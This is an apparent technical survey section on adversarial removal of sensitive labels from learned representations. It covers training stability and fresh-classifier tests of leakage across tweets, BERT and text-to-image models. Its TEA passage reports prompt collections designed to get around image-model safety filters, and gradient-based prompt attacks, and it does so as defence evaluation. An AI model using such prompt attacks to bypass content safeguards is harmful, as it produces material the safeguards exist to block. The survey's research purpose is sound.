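Clipping limits the size of the gradient that reaches the encoder from the classifier. Jung and Kim capped gradients at 0.1 while they trained a text encoder against a classifier of 1,151 speakers. Six listeners rated the resulting speech higher than speech produced without adversarial training, both for similarity to the target speaker (3.33 versus 2.38) and for naturalness (3.04 versus 2.17). This comparison tests adversarial training as a whole, so it is not evidence for clipping, and both systems were rated on very few sentences. Clipping also leaves gradients below the cap unchanged, so it would not stop the circling near a saddle point.

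### Training the classifier further

If the classifier falls behind, an obvious remedy is to give it more steps for each encoder step. Danskin's theorem justifies this, and Hamm uses it to find the slope of the payoff once the classifier has responded. The theorem assumes that the set of classifiers is compact and that the payoff and its slope in w are continuous in both players' weights. If several classifiers tie for best, the slope in any direction is the smallest of the payoff's slopes in that direction across those classifiers.

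When the best classifier is unique, the gradient of the encoder's objective can be computed with that classifier held fixed, because a small change in the classifier near its optimum has no first-order effect on the loss. The encoder can therefore train without differentiating through the classifier's training. Hamm's earlier work used a 1987 algorithm by Kiwiel, which converges to a stationary point under further smoothness conditions. It was slow in practice because each iteration had to search for a descent direction.

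If v is limited to between −B and B in the scalar game, the best classifier is v = B when w is positive and v = −B when w is negative. An encoder trained against the best classifier at every step moves towards zero from either side instead of circling. With a fixed step size h, however, w keeps overshooting zero by about hB/2 (0.05 for B = 1 and h = 0.1), so smaller steps reduce the overshoot.

In practice, a network can be trained with only a limited number of classifier steps per encoder step, and Mescheder and colleagues show that a fixed number does not make the Dirac-GAN converge. With step size h and n classifier steps per encoder step, the eigenvalues of the combined update still have absolute value 1 as long as h√n is below 4. Unequal step sizes do not make it converge either. If the classifier's step size is α and the encoder's is β, each step of simultaneous training multiplies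 the squared distance from the equilibrium, suitably scaled for the two rates, by 1 + αβ/4, so the parameters still move outwards.

More classifier training can also worsen stalling. With B = 6, the best classifier at w = 1 pushes with a force of only 0.015. Extra classifier steps therefore work best when the encoder's loss still gives a strong gradient against a confident classifier. Pittaluga and colleagues used such a loss and trained the classifier for 5,000 steps before starting the encoder. They then cut the encoder's learning rate by about 44% every 200,000 steps but kept the classifier's constant, so by the end of training the classifier's rate was ten times the encoder's. They say this schedule had a significant effect on how well the encoder resisted later classifiers, but they give no comparison without it.

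### Penalising the classifier's slope

The circling stops if something pulls the classifier back towards v = 0. A penalty of (m/2)v² on the classifier's weight changes its update to v ← v + h(cw − mv). Without a task term, the eigenvalues have real part −m/2 for m below 1, and simultaneous steps near the saddle point converge if h is below 4m. With h = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the distance to the saddle point halves in about 184 steps.

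In a network, the corresponding penalty is on the squared gradient of the classifier's score with respect to its input. For the linear score vz, this squared gradient is v². Mescheder and colleagues prove that generative adversarial networks (GANs) with such a penalty converge at a linear rate or faster when they start close enough to the equilibrium, with either simultaneous or alternating steps. The penalty can apply to the real data alone or to the generated data alone. A related penalty used with Wasserstein GANs pushes the gradient's length towards a positive value instead of zero, and it does not make the Dirac-GAN converge.

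They also trained networks on ImageNet's thousand categories and on portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Training was stable with the penalty, whereas the networks soon produced only a few kinds of image without it.

The convergence proof assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator is zero on the data at the equilibrium. Label removal breaks this assumption when the label conflicts with the task, because the classifier then needs a non-zero slope to hold the encoder in place. In the scalar game with a task, the penalty pulls v below 2k, the value that keeps w at 0. For small m, the equilibrium moves to w ≈ 4mk. With k = 0.5 and m = 0.05, the equilibrium is at w ≈ 0.10, and the classifier's loss there is 0.65, close to the 0.69 it would get by guessing. But an unpenalised classifier can still recover every label from the sign of the code. With k = 1.2, the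 same penalty puts the equilibrium at w ≈ 0.65.

A penalty centred on v = 2k would cause no leak, but in a network nobody knows the corresponding weights in advance.

Adding random noise to the classifier's input also steadies training. In the scalar game, normal noise with standard deviation σ in the code has the same first-order effect as a penalty with m = σ²/4. Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence for such noise in the Dirac-GAN. If the released code includes the noise, later classifiers also receive noisy input. With k = 0.5 and σ² = 0.2, which matches m = 0.05, w is again near 0.1, but the best possible guess of the label is right only about 58% of the time. If the engineer adds the noise only during training and releases the clean code, the label is fully recoverable.

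### Looking ahead before each step

Some methods damp the rotation without moving the equilibrium. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes both players' gradients there, and then uses those gradients to update from the original point. When training circles the equilibrium, these gradients turn the update slightly inwards, which more than cancels the outward drift of an ordinary step.

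Higher-order solvers treat training as a differential equation and are designed to follow its continuous path more accurately. The second-order Runge–Kutta method used below averages the gradients at the original point and the trial point. Near the scalar game's saddle point, with no task or penalty and h = 0.1, the methods compare as follows.

| Update | Factor on the squared distance per step | Effect on the distance |
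|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 + h²/4 | Doubles in about 555 steps |
| Second-order Runge–Kutta | 1 + h⁴/64 | Doubles in about 890,000 steps |
| Extragradient | 1 − h²/4 + h⁴/16 | Halves in about 555 steps |

The Runge–Kutta method removes almost all of the outward drift, but it still follows the circle. It helps most when the continuous path already spirals in and ordinary steps would have to be very small. At k = 1.2 it would follow the spiral outwards.

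*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to training with a gradient reversal layer. It treats the encoder, the task predictor and the domain classifier as three players, each able to change only its own weights. This makes the equilibrium condition weaker than in the two-player game, where the encoder and the task predictor can move together. In one example, zero is an equilibrium of the three-player game, but the two-player game has none. Gradient training would still leave that point, because small separate steps by the two cooperating players add up to the joint move that improves their payoff. The paper's convergence results therefore assume a stricter kind of local equilibrium, which rules this case out.

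Near such an equilibrium, the continuous path converges, but ordinary gradient steps converge only below a certain learning rate. Another of their examples has eigenvalues of −2 and about −3 ± 99i. The rotation is so fast that the learning rate must stay below about 0.0006 (the article prints 0.0062). The second-order method is stable up to about 0.0067 in the same example.

Acuna and colleagues tested the solvers on the original domain-adversarial method. In the hardest test, the labelled images were renderings of 3D models and the unlabelled images were real photographs. Accuracy on the photographs was 71.7% when training used gradient descent with momentum and 73.8% when it used the second-order method. With a later domain-adversarial method, switching to the second-order solver raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4% and reduced the number of training steps from 29,500 to 10,500. Each second-order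 step needs two gradient computations, but in their implementation it took less than twice as long as a step of gradient descent. In the first comparison they increased the batch size along with the learning rate, so the solver may not account for the whole gain. These accuracies don't measure how much information about the domain remains in the code.

When Acuna and colleagues trained on one collection of handwritten digits and tested on another, extragradient did worse than plain gradient descent and failed to train at learning rates above 0.006. They attribute this to a limit on its learning rate that they derive from a continuous approximation. A more likely cause is strong curvature in directions without rotation, such as those of the task loss. For a real eigenvalue a, extragradient needs a learning rate below 1/|a|, while plain gradient descent and the second-order method both allow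 rates up to 2/|a|. Rotation alone does not explain the result, since in the example with eigenvalues −3 ± 99i extragradient is stable up to about 0.011, a higher rate than the second-order method allows.

Consensus optimisation, a 2017 method, did slightly better in those experiments than both plain descent and extragradient when carefully tuned. It adds a term to every update that shrinks the overall size of the players' gradients. The term damps rotation and leaves the equilibrium in place, but it also attracts training to points where the gradients vanish that are not saddle points. In the scalar game with k = 1.2, giving the term a weight of 0.5 makes w = 0, v = 2.4 attract nearby paths, although the encoder could gain by moving away. This happens to be useful for label removal, because w = 0 hides the label.

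A 2025 theorem by Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, for wide networks with hidden convexity, is one of the few that guarantee convergence to a saddle point from random initial weights. Their method uses alternating steps because simultaneous ones can diverge even in games of this kind. The strongly convex terms in the payoff provide damping, as m does in the scalar game. The number of steps needed grows with the cube of the ratio between the payoff's smoothness constant and its strong-convexity constant, so the guaranteed convergence is slower when the damping is weaker.

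### Solving for the classifier exactly

If the classifier's best response has a formula, the encoder can train against it directly, without a second player whose updates could make training circle. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, do this with a neural encoder in a method called OptNet-ARL. They replace both the co-trained classifier and the task predictor with kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. For each batch, OptNet-ARL solves both regressions exactly and differentiates the solutions with respect to the codes. The computation grows with the cube of the batch size, but in a small synthetic test any batch of more than about 25 examples gave similar results.

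In the scalar game with squared error and a penalty of γv², the best classifier is v = w/(w² + γ) and its penalised loss is

γ/(w² + γ).

The encoder then only has to maximize a function that peaks at w = 0. But the peak is narrow when γ is small. With γ = 0.0001, the value Sadeghi and colleagues use for their regressions, the slope at w = 1 is only 0.0002. An exact solver removes the circling but can leave the encoder stalled far from the peak, where the gradient is too small to outweigh even a weak task. The penalty also moves the equilibrium slightly, to about w = kγ/2 when the task has weight k.

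The experiments suggest that exact solving makes training more reliable. On German credit records, with age as the hidden label, the encoder was frozen after each of five runs and new classifiers were trained.

| Training method | Accuracy on creditworthiness | Accuracy on age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 76.5% ± 1.1 | 87.1% ± 5.7 |
| Extragradient with Adam | 75.6% ± 1.7 | 86.8% ± 4.1 |
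| OptNet-ARL | 76.7% ± 2.2 | 80.1% ± 1.5 |

Always guessing the more common age group would be right 81% of the time, and a classifier trained on the raw records reached 87%. Measured by accuracy, the two gradient methods had therefore removed almost no information about age. On the Adult records, all three methods reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to the level of guessing.

The methods compared also used codes of different sizes. OptNet-ARL used a single entry on both datasets, and the gradient methods used 50. Sadeghi and colleagues scaled each code to length 1, so a code with one entry can only be +1 or −1. A single bit that carries the task label has little room for the hidden label, which may explain part of the improvement.

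Another experiment used 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and the encoder had to hide smiling while predicting high cheekbones, a related feature. Getting a reliable encoder took five runs at each trade-off weight with either gradient method and two with OptNet-ARL, whose runs were also faster. OptNet-ARL gave a better and more stable trade-off between predicting cheekbones and hiding smiling, and a code with one entry was more stable than one with 128. When the encoder had to predict smiling and hide gender, which are almost unrelated in these photographs, all the methods hid gender without losing accuracy on smiling.

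### Several classifiers at once

Training several classifiers makes the encoder less likely to hide the label from all of them. Hamm gives an objective for several hidden labels, in which each label has its own classifier and the encoder raises a weighted sum of the classifiers' losses. The same form works for several classifiers of a single label. Since the classifiers do not interact, we can treat them as a single larger classifier, and the two-player analysis still applies.

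Adding classifiers does not by itself stop the circling. Suppose the scalar game has ten classifiers with different weights, each trains on its own loss, and the encoder raises their average loss. Near the saddle point, every classifier's weight changes by the same amount, hw/2, in each step, so the differences between the weights stay constant. The encoder responds only to the average weight, which circles with w just as a single v would.

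The result changes if the encoder trains against whichever classifier currently has the lowest loss. With one classifier at v = 1 and another at v = −1, the first has the lower loss when w is positive and the second when w is negative. In either case, training against the classifier with the lower loss pushes w towards zero, as an exact best response would. For this to work in a network, the classifiers would have to differ enough that at least one could detect the label wherever the encoder moves it.

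## Tests of whether the label is gone

A co-trained classifier that ends training no better than guessing is weak evidence that the label is gone, because a different classifier might still recover it. The encoder may have changed how the code represents the label faster than the classifier could adapt. The classifier may also have had too few training steps or an unsuitable learning rate, or it may be too simple to detect the pattern that carries the label.

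The encoder has also been trained throughout to make this one classifier fail. Its success is comparable to a model's accuracy on its training data, which usually overstates its accuracy on other data.

### Freezing the encoder and training again

The standard test replaces the co-trained classifier with new ones:

1. Freeze the encoder's weights.
2. Encode labelled examples and divide them into training, validation and test sets. The test set should contain examples that the encoder never saw.
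3. Train several kinds of fresh classifier from random starting weights, such as logistic regression, a kernel classifier and networks of different depths, until their validation loss stops falling.
4. Pick the best of them on the validation set and measure it on the test set.
5. Compare the result with the base rate.

Freezing the encoder gives the classifiers a fixed target. Training them for a long time and trying a range of architectures helps avoid missing the label because a classifier was undertrained or had an unsuitable architecture. The best classifier is chosen on a validation set, because if it were chosen on the test set, its score there would be partly due to luck.

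A fresh classifier can take a long time to converge. In experiments by Pittaluga and colleagues, fresh classifiers reached up to 84% accuracy where the co-trained ones had stayed near 50%. They trained each fresh classifier until its validation accuracy stopped improving, then cut the learning rate to a tenth and continued until it stopped improving again. This took between 1 million and 4.5 million steps on the codes, compared with 860,000 steps to train the encoder. On the original photographs, every classifier passed 90% within 20,000 steps, but a test of the codes that stopped after 20,000 steps would probably have missed much of the leak.

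The test set also has to be large. If a classifier is guessing a balanced label, its measured accuracy can easily be seven percentage points away from 50% on 200 test examples, but only about one point away on 10,000. Accuracy at the base rate on a small test set therefore doesn't rule out a substantial leak.

Accuracy can hide a leak when one label is much more common. The inference advantage that Zhao and colleagues use avoids this problem. In the earlier code, with one group 65% smiling and the other 95% smiling, no classifier is more accurate than always answering "smiling". But a classifier that answers "smiling" only for the second group gives that answer for 59% of smiling faces and 13% of non-smiling faces, an advantage of 0.47.

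Testing other labels shows whether the encoder removed the chosen one or discarded most of its input. Pittaluga and colleagues trained one encoder to hide army bases and another to hide airfields, and gave neither any other task. Fresh classifiers recognised army bases 75.4% of the time from the first encoder's codes and 63.9% from the second's, so the second encoder hid army bases better without being trained to. Classifiers still recognised airfields, its own target, 81.1% of the time. The labels an encoder had to keep recognisable also affected how well it hid army bases. When it had to preserve airport terminals, accuracy on army bases was 65.3%. This rose to 71.7% when it also had to preserve alleys, and to 80.7% when airfields were added.

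### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) made the best-known use of this test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, with two collections of tweets. For the first, an earlier model had estimated each author's race from location and wording, and they kept only tweets where the model's confidence was above 80%. The race labels therefore partly reflect dialect, which makes them unusually easy to predict from text. The second came from 436 Twitter users, whose gender and age group (18–34 or 35 and over) annotators had determined from their profiles.

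Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word. They trained it to predict either whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user, after deleting the emojis and mentions from the text. Each dataset had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time on both the task and the hidden label.

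The encoder was trained through a gradient reversal layer against a co-trained classifier with one hidden layer of 300 units. The encoder was then frozen, and a new classifier with the same architecture was trained on the same tweets. The last column of the table shows how far the co-trained classifier's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Hidden label | Fresh classifier, ordinary encoder | Fresh classifier, adversarial encoder | Co-trained classifier's distance from 50% |
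|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable signal about race in the sentiment task, but very little of the signal about gender. Yet gender and age looked the best hidden when judged by the co-trained classifier. That classifier and the one used to measure the recoverable signal had the same architecture and data, so the gap between their results comes from differences in how they were trained, not in what they could represent. With 10,000 evaluation tweets, an accuracy of 56.0% is about twelve standard errors above chance. The margin is less certain for gender and age because tweets by the same person are not independent.

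Evaluating on the original tweets gives the encoder an advantage, because it had trained to remove the label from the same tweets that the fresh classifier then learned from. On 166,000 new tweets, the fresh classifier's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the co-trained opponent by enlarging its hidden layer, changing its weight λ or using several opponents with different starting weights. The fresh classifier always had 300 hidden units. Its accuracy fell in these ranges across the settings they tried, excluding one where the model failed to learn the sentiment task.

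| Co-trained opponent | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: one network, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 500 to 8,000 units | 56.2–58.1% | 55.4–58.9% | 54.3–60.2% |
| λ from 0.5 to 5 | 56.8–60.2% | 54.9–57.8% | 53.2–58.5% |
| Two to five networks | 54.8–57.4% | 54.1–56.4% | 55.7–58.8% |

Some settings helped, but none worked best for every label and none removed the leak. For race, a larger network or a different weight did slightly worse than the standard setting, and only the use of five opponents together did better. The results vary irregularly with size and weight, so part of the difference may be chance variation between runs. Stronger opposition also made training less stable. With λ = 5 the sentiment task stayed at 50%, and with ten opponents the main task did not train. Restarting the opponent at intervals, giving it a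 head start, adding layers and using dropout brought no further improvement.

The leak was larger when sentiment and race were correlated in the training data, as they often would be in practice. Elazar and Goldberg trained the fresh classifier on balanced tweets so that it could not use sentiment as a stand-in for race. It predicted race correctly 73.5% of the time from an ordinary encoder and 60.6% after standard adversarial training. Larger opponents raised the second figure to between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using five opponents lowered it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%.

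The gap could come from overfitting, where the encoder removes the label completely from its training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training fresh classifiers on 90% of the encoder's own training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the codes of the training tweets still contained information about the label.

Elazar and Goldberg also looked at where the leak came from. Combining the word vectors of an ordinary encoder with the recurrent layer of a well-guarded one gave 59.3% accuracy on race, while the reverse combination gave 67.8%, so most of the leak came from the recurrent layer. Rare words contributed too. Ten separately trained classifiers predicted the author's race consistently for some tweets and split evenly on others, and the tweets with consistent predictions contained rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg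 suggest that the encoder sees such words too seldom in training to remove the information they carry about race.

### Fine-tuned BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues found a much larger gap when they used adversarial training as a baseline for their linear method, R-LACE. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies, using a gradient reversal layer and a co-trained classifier for gender. They tried a linear co-trained classifier and one with a hidden layer of 300 units, and the accuracy of both fell close to chance during training.

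| Model | Gender, fresh classifier | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without an adversary | 96.9% | 85.1% |
| Linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% |
| Adversary with a hidden layer | 99.6% | 84.9% |
| Always guessing the more common label | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Gender was easier to recover after adversarial training than after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy at predicting profession hardly changed, which also suggests that the encoder had not lost much information. Adversarial training did not narrow the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates either. The gap was 0.123 without an adversary, and 0.124 and 0.128 with one.

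R-LACE protects only against linear classifiers, so the fresh classifiers in this comparison were presumably linear. If so, a fresh linear classifier recovered gender almost perfectly from codes on which the co-trained linear classifier had failed, and the co-trained classifier failed because it was badly matched with a fast-changing encoder, not because it was too simple. BERT's many layers can change the codes substantially in a few steps. The results are averages over five runs and vary by less than 0.1 points for the adversarial models, so one unlucky run cannot explain them. They may still depend on the learning rates and on λ, and other settings might hide gender better.

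### How strong were the tests behind reported successes?

Xie and colleagues trained fresh logistic regression classifiers to predict gender or age from the codes on three data sets used in fairness research. The classifiers did about as well as always guessing the more common label. But logistic regression is linear, and the co-trained classifier was a three-layer network, so the test was weaker than the classifier the encoder had already trained against. Such a test can detect when the co-trained classifier has fallen behind the encoder, as it probably would have done for BERT, but it can't detect a non-linear pattern. One of the data sets, the German credit records, also has only 1,000 people, so its results have a wide margin of error.

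The result was clearer on Xie and colleagues' face photographs. Logistic regression identified the lighting 96% of the time from the original images and 57% of the time from the codes. Guessing gives about 20%, so roughly half of the recoverable signal remained. Xie and colleagues present this as successful filtering, and identification of the person did improve. They also plotted the images and codes in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The original images clustered by lighting and the codes by person. The plot makes the removal look complete because a two-dimensional picture shows only the strongest patterns.

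In the translation experiment, where the hidden label was the source language, the evidence for removal is indirect. Adding the adversary raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 35.3 to 36.1 for French and from 27.6 to 28.1 for German. Better translation is a good reason to use the method, but BLEU does not measure how easily someone could identify the language from the code.

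Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on gender, age and education in the Adult census records, and on age and ethnicity in more than 20,000 face photographs. They repeated each experiment ten times and reported the adversary's error rate next to the minimum error that their theorem guarantees. The measured error exceeded this minimum for every representation-learning method, which they take as support for the theory.

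This check would not reveal a weak adversary, because the guarantee was calculated from a trained adversary's loss. If the adversary has learned nothing about a balanced label, its error of 50% is above the guaranteed 19%, even if the label is easy to read from the code. The comparison can still rank the methods if the adversary was about equally good against each, but it does not measure how much a stronger attacker would recover.

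### TEA and text-to-image models

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial removal to text-to-image models, which consist of a text encoder and a generator that makes an image from the encoder's output. The aim is to stop the model from producing a chosen concept, such as explicit images, an artist's style or a celebrity's face. The paper also cites work that uses the same idea to remove the influence of particular training examples from image classifiers and to make language models less toxic.

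TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) changes only the text encoder and leaves the generator frozen. The label to be hidden is whether a prompt contains a given concept. For explicit images, a language model wrote 50 prompts with the concept and five harmless counterparts, called anchors, for each. A co-trained classifier learns to tell concept prompts from anchors using the vector of each word or word fragment. The encoder trains with the flipped-label loss to make concept prompts look like anchors, and a second term keeps the anchors' vectors close to their original directions. Training takes about five seconds.

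A version of the domain-adaptation bound motivates the method. Let R_c and R_a be the probabilities that concept prompts and anchor prompts produce an image with the concept, and let d be the H-divergence between their codes. Then

R_c ≤ R_a + d/2.

The anchors are harmless, so R_a is close to zero as long as the encoder still encodes them as before. If no classifier in the family can distinguish concept codes from anchor codes, concept prompts are harmless too. This conclusion requires the family to include classifiers based on how likely the generator is to draw the concept from a given code.

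Farashah and colleagues also prove an equilibrium theorem. It restricts the encoder to versions that keep the anchors' codes within an average distance δ of the originals, and it makes two assumptions:

- The classifier can be any function of the code.
- Some encoder within the limit gives concept prompts and anchors exactly the same distribution of codes.

Let q_c and q_a be the two distributions. The best classifier outputs q_c/(q_c + q_a). With this classifier, the encoder's objective equals −log 2 plus the KL divergence of q_c from the average of q_c and q_a, which is lowest exactly when the distributions are equal. An encoder that makes them equal and a classifier that always outputs ½ form an equilibrium, because the classifier cannot separate identical distributions and changing the encoder has no effect on a constant output.

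The theorem proves that this equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one or that training reaches it. The second assumption is also hard to satisfy. Each of the 50 concept prompts in the training data has one code, so together they produce at most 50 different codes. The two distributions can match only if the 250 anchors also share at most 50 codes. Anchors with different meanings would then need the same code, which a small δ rules out. The training also differs from the theorem by comparing individual word vectors instead of whole prompts.

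Farashah and colleagues tested what remained by averaging the word vectors at each layer of the encoder and training fresh linear classifiers to separate concept prompts from anchors. Separability fell at every transformer layer, most in the last ones. Concept prompts remained almost perfectly separable from unrelated image captions, so the encoder had not collapsed. The test is a useful but limited check on the co-trained classifier. The generator takes the individual vectors as input, not their average, and is far from linear, so the bound may require rules that linear classifiers on the averaged vectors cannot represent.

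The generated images provide stronger evidence. Prompts from three published collections, designed to get around safety measures, made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce explicit images 92.6% of the time on average. TEA reduced this to 1.1%, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it reduced the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. When attackers could use the model's gradients to search for prompts, they still succeeded less often against TEA than against the other methods compared. TEA made images match ordinary captions slightly less well, lowering the score from 31.5 to 30.7 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

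Information can remain in vectors that the classifier isn't applied to. In one experiment, Farashah and colleagues applied the adversarial loss only to the words that name the concept. In a text encoder, each word's vector also depends on other words in the prompt, so the concept remained in the vectors of the surrounding words. On the hardest of the three collections, attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when the loss covered every word.

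The choice of detector also affects the measured rate. Farashah and colleagues moved the encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev without further training. On one collection, a detector of exposed body parts still flagged 48.1% of the images, while a vision-language model trained to judge safety flagged 16.5% of the same images. Examples that the first detector flagged showed people wearing clothes.

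All these attacks vary the prompt and keep the generator fixed. A fresh-classifier test trains a new classifier on the codes. The nearest equivalent here would be to retrain the generator on the altered encoder's output, but Farashah and colleagues leave attacks that fine-tune the model to future work. Their results are good evidence that the method achieves its purpose of stopping the existing generator from producing the concept, but not that the concept is absent from the codes.

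### What a set of classifiers can establish

Every successful fresh classifier gives a lower bound on leakage. For a balanced binary label, accuracy a implies an inference advantage of at least 2a − 1, so the 56.0% accuracy on race in tweets implies an advantage of at least 0.12. A held-out cross-entropy of L implies that the code contains at least H(S) − L of information about the label, where H(S) is the label's entropy. An error rate e gives a similar bound, because the remaining uncertainty about the label is at most the binary entropy h(e). For the BERT codes, where accuracy was 99.6%, at least 0.96 of the 1.00 bits about gender remained.

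A classifier's failure to predict the label does not put an upper bound on how well the label can be predicted from the encoder's output, because another classifier might succeed. Logistic regression is a partial exception. Its loss is convex, so training can find the best linear classifier, and that classifier's performance on a large test set shows how well any linear classifier could do. A neural network may fail only because training missed a good solution.

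A certificate that the label is gone has to cover classifiers that nobody has tried. Exact linear erasure gives such a certificate for linear classifiers on the data used to fit it, because it makes the class means equal, and no linear classifier can then recover the label from that data.

When an encoder can output only a few different codes, counting them can limit how well any classifier could recover the label. If there are 16 possible codes and 10,000 new examples from each group, a tester can count how often each group receives each code and add up the differences to get the largest advantage any classifier could have on those examples. With 95% confidence, the true figure exceeds the measured one by no more than about 0.05. With 1,024 codes the margin grows to 0.38, and reducing it to about 0.04 takes a million examples per group. The one-entry codes of OptNet-ARL, which could only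 be +1 or −1, would be easy to certify this way. If every example has its own code, as with most networks, counting gives no useful limit.

Liao and colleagues propose estimating the mutual information between code and label to verify that no adversary, whatever its computing power, can reliably infer the label. Mutual information would be the right quantity if it were known exactly, but it has to be estimated. Estimators for codes with many entries either train a network, and so can miss label information that a classifier would miss, or need a number of samples that grows rapidly with the number of entries. A low estimate is useful additional evidence that the label is gone, but does not prove it.

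Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, report that minimising their variational bound on label leakage works as well as or better than adversarial methods. But the bound cannot certify that the label is gone, because one of its terms is unknown for data such as photographs.

Random noise does give a certificate for codes of any size, provided that the released code includes it. Suppose the encoder's output always lies within distance 1 of the origin, and the system then adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. Two outputs are at most 2 apart, so no classifier can have an advantage above

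2Φ(1/σ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 10 the limit is 0.08, so nobody can guess a balanced label correctly more than 54% of the time. The guarantee holds however the encoder was trained, but it applies equally to every other label. A balanced task label would also be at most 54% predictable from the same code.
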